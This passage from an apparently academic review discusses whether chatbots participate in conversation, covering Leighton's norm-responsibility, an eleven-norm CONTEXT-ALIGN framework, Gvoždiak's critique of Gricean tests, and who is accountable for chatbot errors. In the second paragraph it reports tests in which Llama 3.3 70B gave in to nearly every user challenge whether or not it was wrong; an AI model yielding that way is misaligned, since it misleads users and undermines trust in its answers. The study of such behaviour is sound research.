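Leighton proposes starting with what these theories have in common. People use language to coordinate, which requires them to respond to what others say, repair misunderstandings and correct mistakes. In one example, a user asks what Paris is known for, gets an answer about France, and then clarifies, "I meant Paris, Texas." The chatbot apologises and describes that city's replica Eiffel Tower. Leighton considers this genuine participation and calls the ability behind it norm-sensitivity. Norm-responsibility also requires a speaker to recognise a claim as her own commitment, defend it or take it back, and bear the consequences. Leighton thinks current models lack this entirely.

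Leighton points out that a chatbot may accept a correction about the capital of Australia and repeat the mistake in the next conversation. But a person with amnesia might do the same and still be able to take responsibility for what they said during the conversation. The example is better evidence of poor memory than of a lack of responsibility.

A single apology also isn't enough to show norm-sensitivity. In Basta and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B gave in to nearly everyone who challenged it, and whether it was actually mistaken made little difference. The GPT-6 models were much better at distinguishing being challenged from being mistaken. However, GPT-5 often failed to adopt short names that people proposed in the tangram game. By Leighton's own standard, then, models take part in conversation to very different degrees, which researchers can measure.

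### Eleven norms for an assistant

Sterken and Kirkpatrick mostly leave the theory of meaning aside and ask how an assistant should handle context. Their framework, called CONTEXT-ALIGN, contains eleven norms:

| Norm | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Context-sensitive words | Interpret words like "here" and "tall" according to the situation |
| Common ground | Notice how each remark changes what the partners take for granted, and keep different conversations apart |
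| Conversational score | Keep track of the moves people make, and repair the record after a breakdown |
| Topic | Follow which question the partners are trying to answer |
| Accommodation | Take in corrections without making the user repeat everything |
| Inference | Understand and produce implicatures and other indirect speech as people do |
| Ethics | Follow ethical principles without disproportionate harm to the conversation |
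| Audience | Work out or ask whom a text is for, instead of mixing norms that don't fit together |
| Repair | Point out misunderstandings and ask the user to resolve them |
| Openness | Let users check how it understands the context |
| Memory | Use what it learned in earlier conversations, within the limits of privacy |

The norm about topic explains how a remark can be relevant without mentioning the subject. If two people are deciding where to eat, "My knee is hurting" suggests choosing a restaurant nearby, whereas "Route 20 is the longest road in the US" doesn't help them decide.

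Sterken and Kirkpatrick doubt that current kinds of models can satisfy all the norms. An assistant that forgets the start of a conversation may contradict itself or lose track of who "he" is. One that remembers everything may answer a question about a bill with advice about a software fault the user mentioned earlier. Users also have to spell out what people would normally leave implicit or work out together, such as who an explanation is for. Training also gives an assistant a fixed manner, whereas a professor can joke at dinner and be formal in a lecture.

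They are inclined to think these limits can't be overcome even in principle, but allow that they may be wrong. The memory problem looks more like a trade-off that developers can improve, and people have to manage it too. Most of the evidence is invented examples and concerns models of the GPT-4 generation. Their claim that users can't get a model to be sarcastic without breaking its safeguards is not true of current chatbots, which will usually be sarcastic if asked.

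The framework only partly avoids the philosophical question. Sterken and Kirkpatrick say that models lack genuine intentionality, and that every norm requires an ability to reason about users' mental states. But researchers can test many of the norms by watching what an assistant does. To test common ground, they could check whether the assistant explains a team's nickname for a supplier to a newcomer but not to the colleague who invented it.

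### Are Grice's maxims the wrong test?

In *Pragmatics beyond Humans*, Gvoždiak (2026) criticises research on models for taking human-centred theories for granted. In a 2025 preprint of the same work, he explains that Grice's theory assumes rational speakers who care about truth, whereas a model produces words according to their probability. He cites experiments in which models did better when the task or the right answer was common in ordinary text, even on tasks with a fixed procedure. He considers the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model a better fit because it describes communication using probabilities.

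The warning is useful, because a test designed for people may measure something else in a model. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, recognised more implied beliefs when it couldn't see the conversation that implied them. But the RSA model is almost as human-centred as Grice's theory. Its speaker knows the facts, avoids falsehoods and wants to inform a listener. RSA's probabilities describe how such a speaker chooses words, not the odds of the next word in a text. The maxims also remain a fair test of an assistant's answers, because people have to use those answers.

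Gvoždiak also argues that, while two people's differing assumptions tend to converge as they talk, a person and a model can never reach a shared context, even in principle, because their presuppositions are incommensurable. He gives little argument for this. Partners need to agree only on what matters to the conversation, and "I meant Paris, Texas" was enough to get the user the right answer.

His complaint that researchers neglect the human side of these conversations is stronger. He cites Hiromu Yakura and colleagues' study of YouTube videos, which found that people increasingly use expressions typical of ChatGPT when they speak.

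### What a hearer can infer without a speaker's intention

Much of Grice's account of implicature still works even if models have no intentions, because the hearer does the reasoning. If a chatbot tells a driver that there is a garage round the corner, he can infer that the garage is probably open, just as he would if a person had told him. He only needs to treat the chatbot as cooperative.

Whether he is right to do so depends on how the chatbot's answers vary with the facts. Suppose that 60% of garages are open at this hour, and that the chatbot mentions the nearest one nine times out of ten if it is open and one time out of ten if it is closed. The probability that a garage it mentions is open is then

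0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93%.

If the chatbot always mentions the nearest garage, the probability that the garage is open stays at 60%, and the driver is wrong to infer anything about opening hours. The calculation doesn't include the speaker's intentions. We expect a person to mention garages that are likely to be open because he wants to help and understands what a stranded driver needs. A chatbot's tendency to do the same has to come from its training or from a tool that looks up opening hours.

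Grice's maxims also still describe what makes an answer useful, and a chatbot can still cancel the suggestion that a garage is open by adding that it shuts at six. Common ground remains in a practical form. If a user asks for "the usual report" and reliably gets the northern sales figures, the phrase works as a request for them whether or not the assistant believes anything about the user.

If a chatbot has no beliefs or intentions, distinctions that depend on the speaker's state of mind, such as the one between flouting and violating a maxim, don't apply to it. Its false statements may then mislead people, but they aren't lies. The driver has drawn a reasonable conclusion from the text, but strictly speaking he hasn't discovered an implicature, because nobody implied anything.

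The driver also loses a speaker he can hold responsible for the answer. If B sends A to a closed garage, A can ask why B thought it was open, and B must justify himself, apologise or lose A's trust. As Sperber argued, speakers are honest largely because they expect such checks. Bender, Gebru and colleagues therefore suggest asking whether a system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the system's output. Leighton holds developers responsible for how they trained the model and what they disclosed about its limits, deployers for where they use it and with what safeguards, and users for how far they rely on it.

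Grice discussed a simpler case of meaning without an individual speaker. A red traffic light means that traffic must stop, but it would be odd to say that the local council meant this each time the light changed. Grice still thought that the light's meaning had something to do with somebody's intentions. A council can likewise be responsible for its traffic lights without having said anything. But it decides in advance what a red light means and when the light will change, while a company can't foresee every sentence its chatbot will write. The company can still accept responsibility for those sentences, as it might for a clerk's mistakes. The driver could then complain to the company about the closed garage, though perhaps nobody had ever believed it was open.
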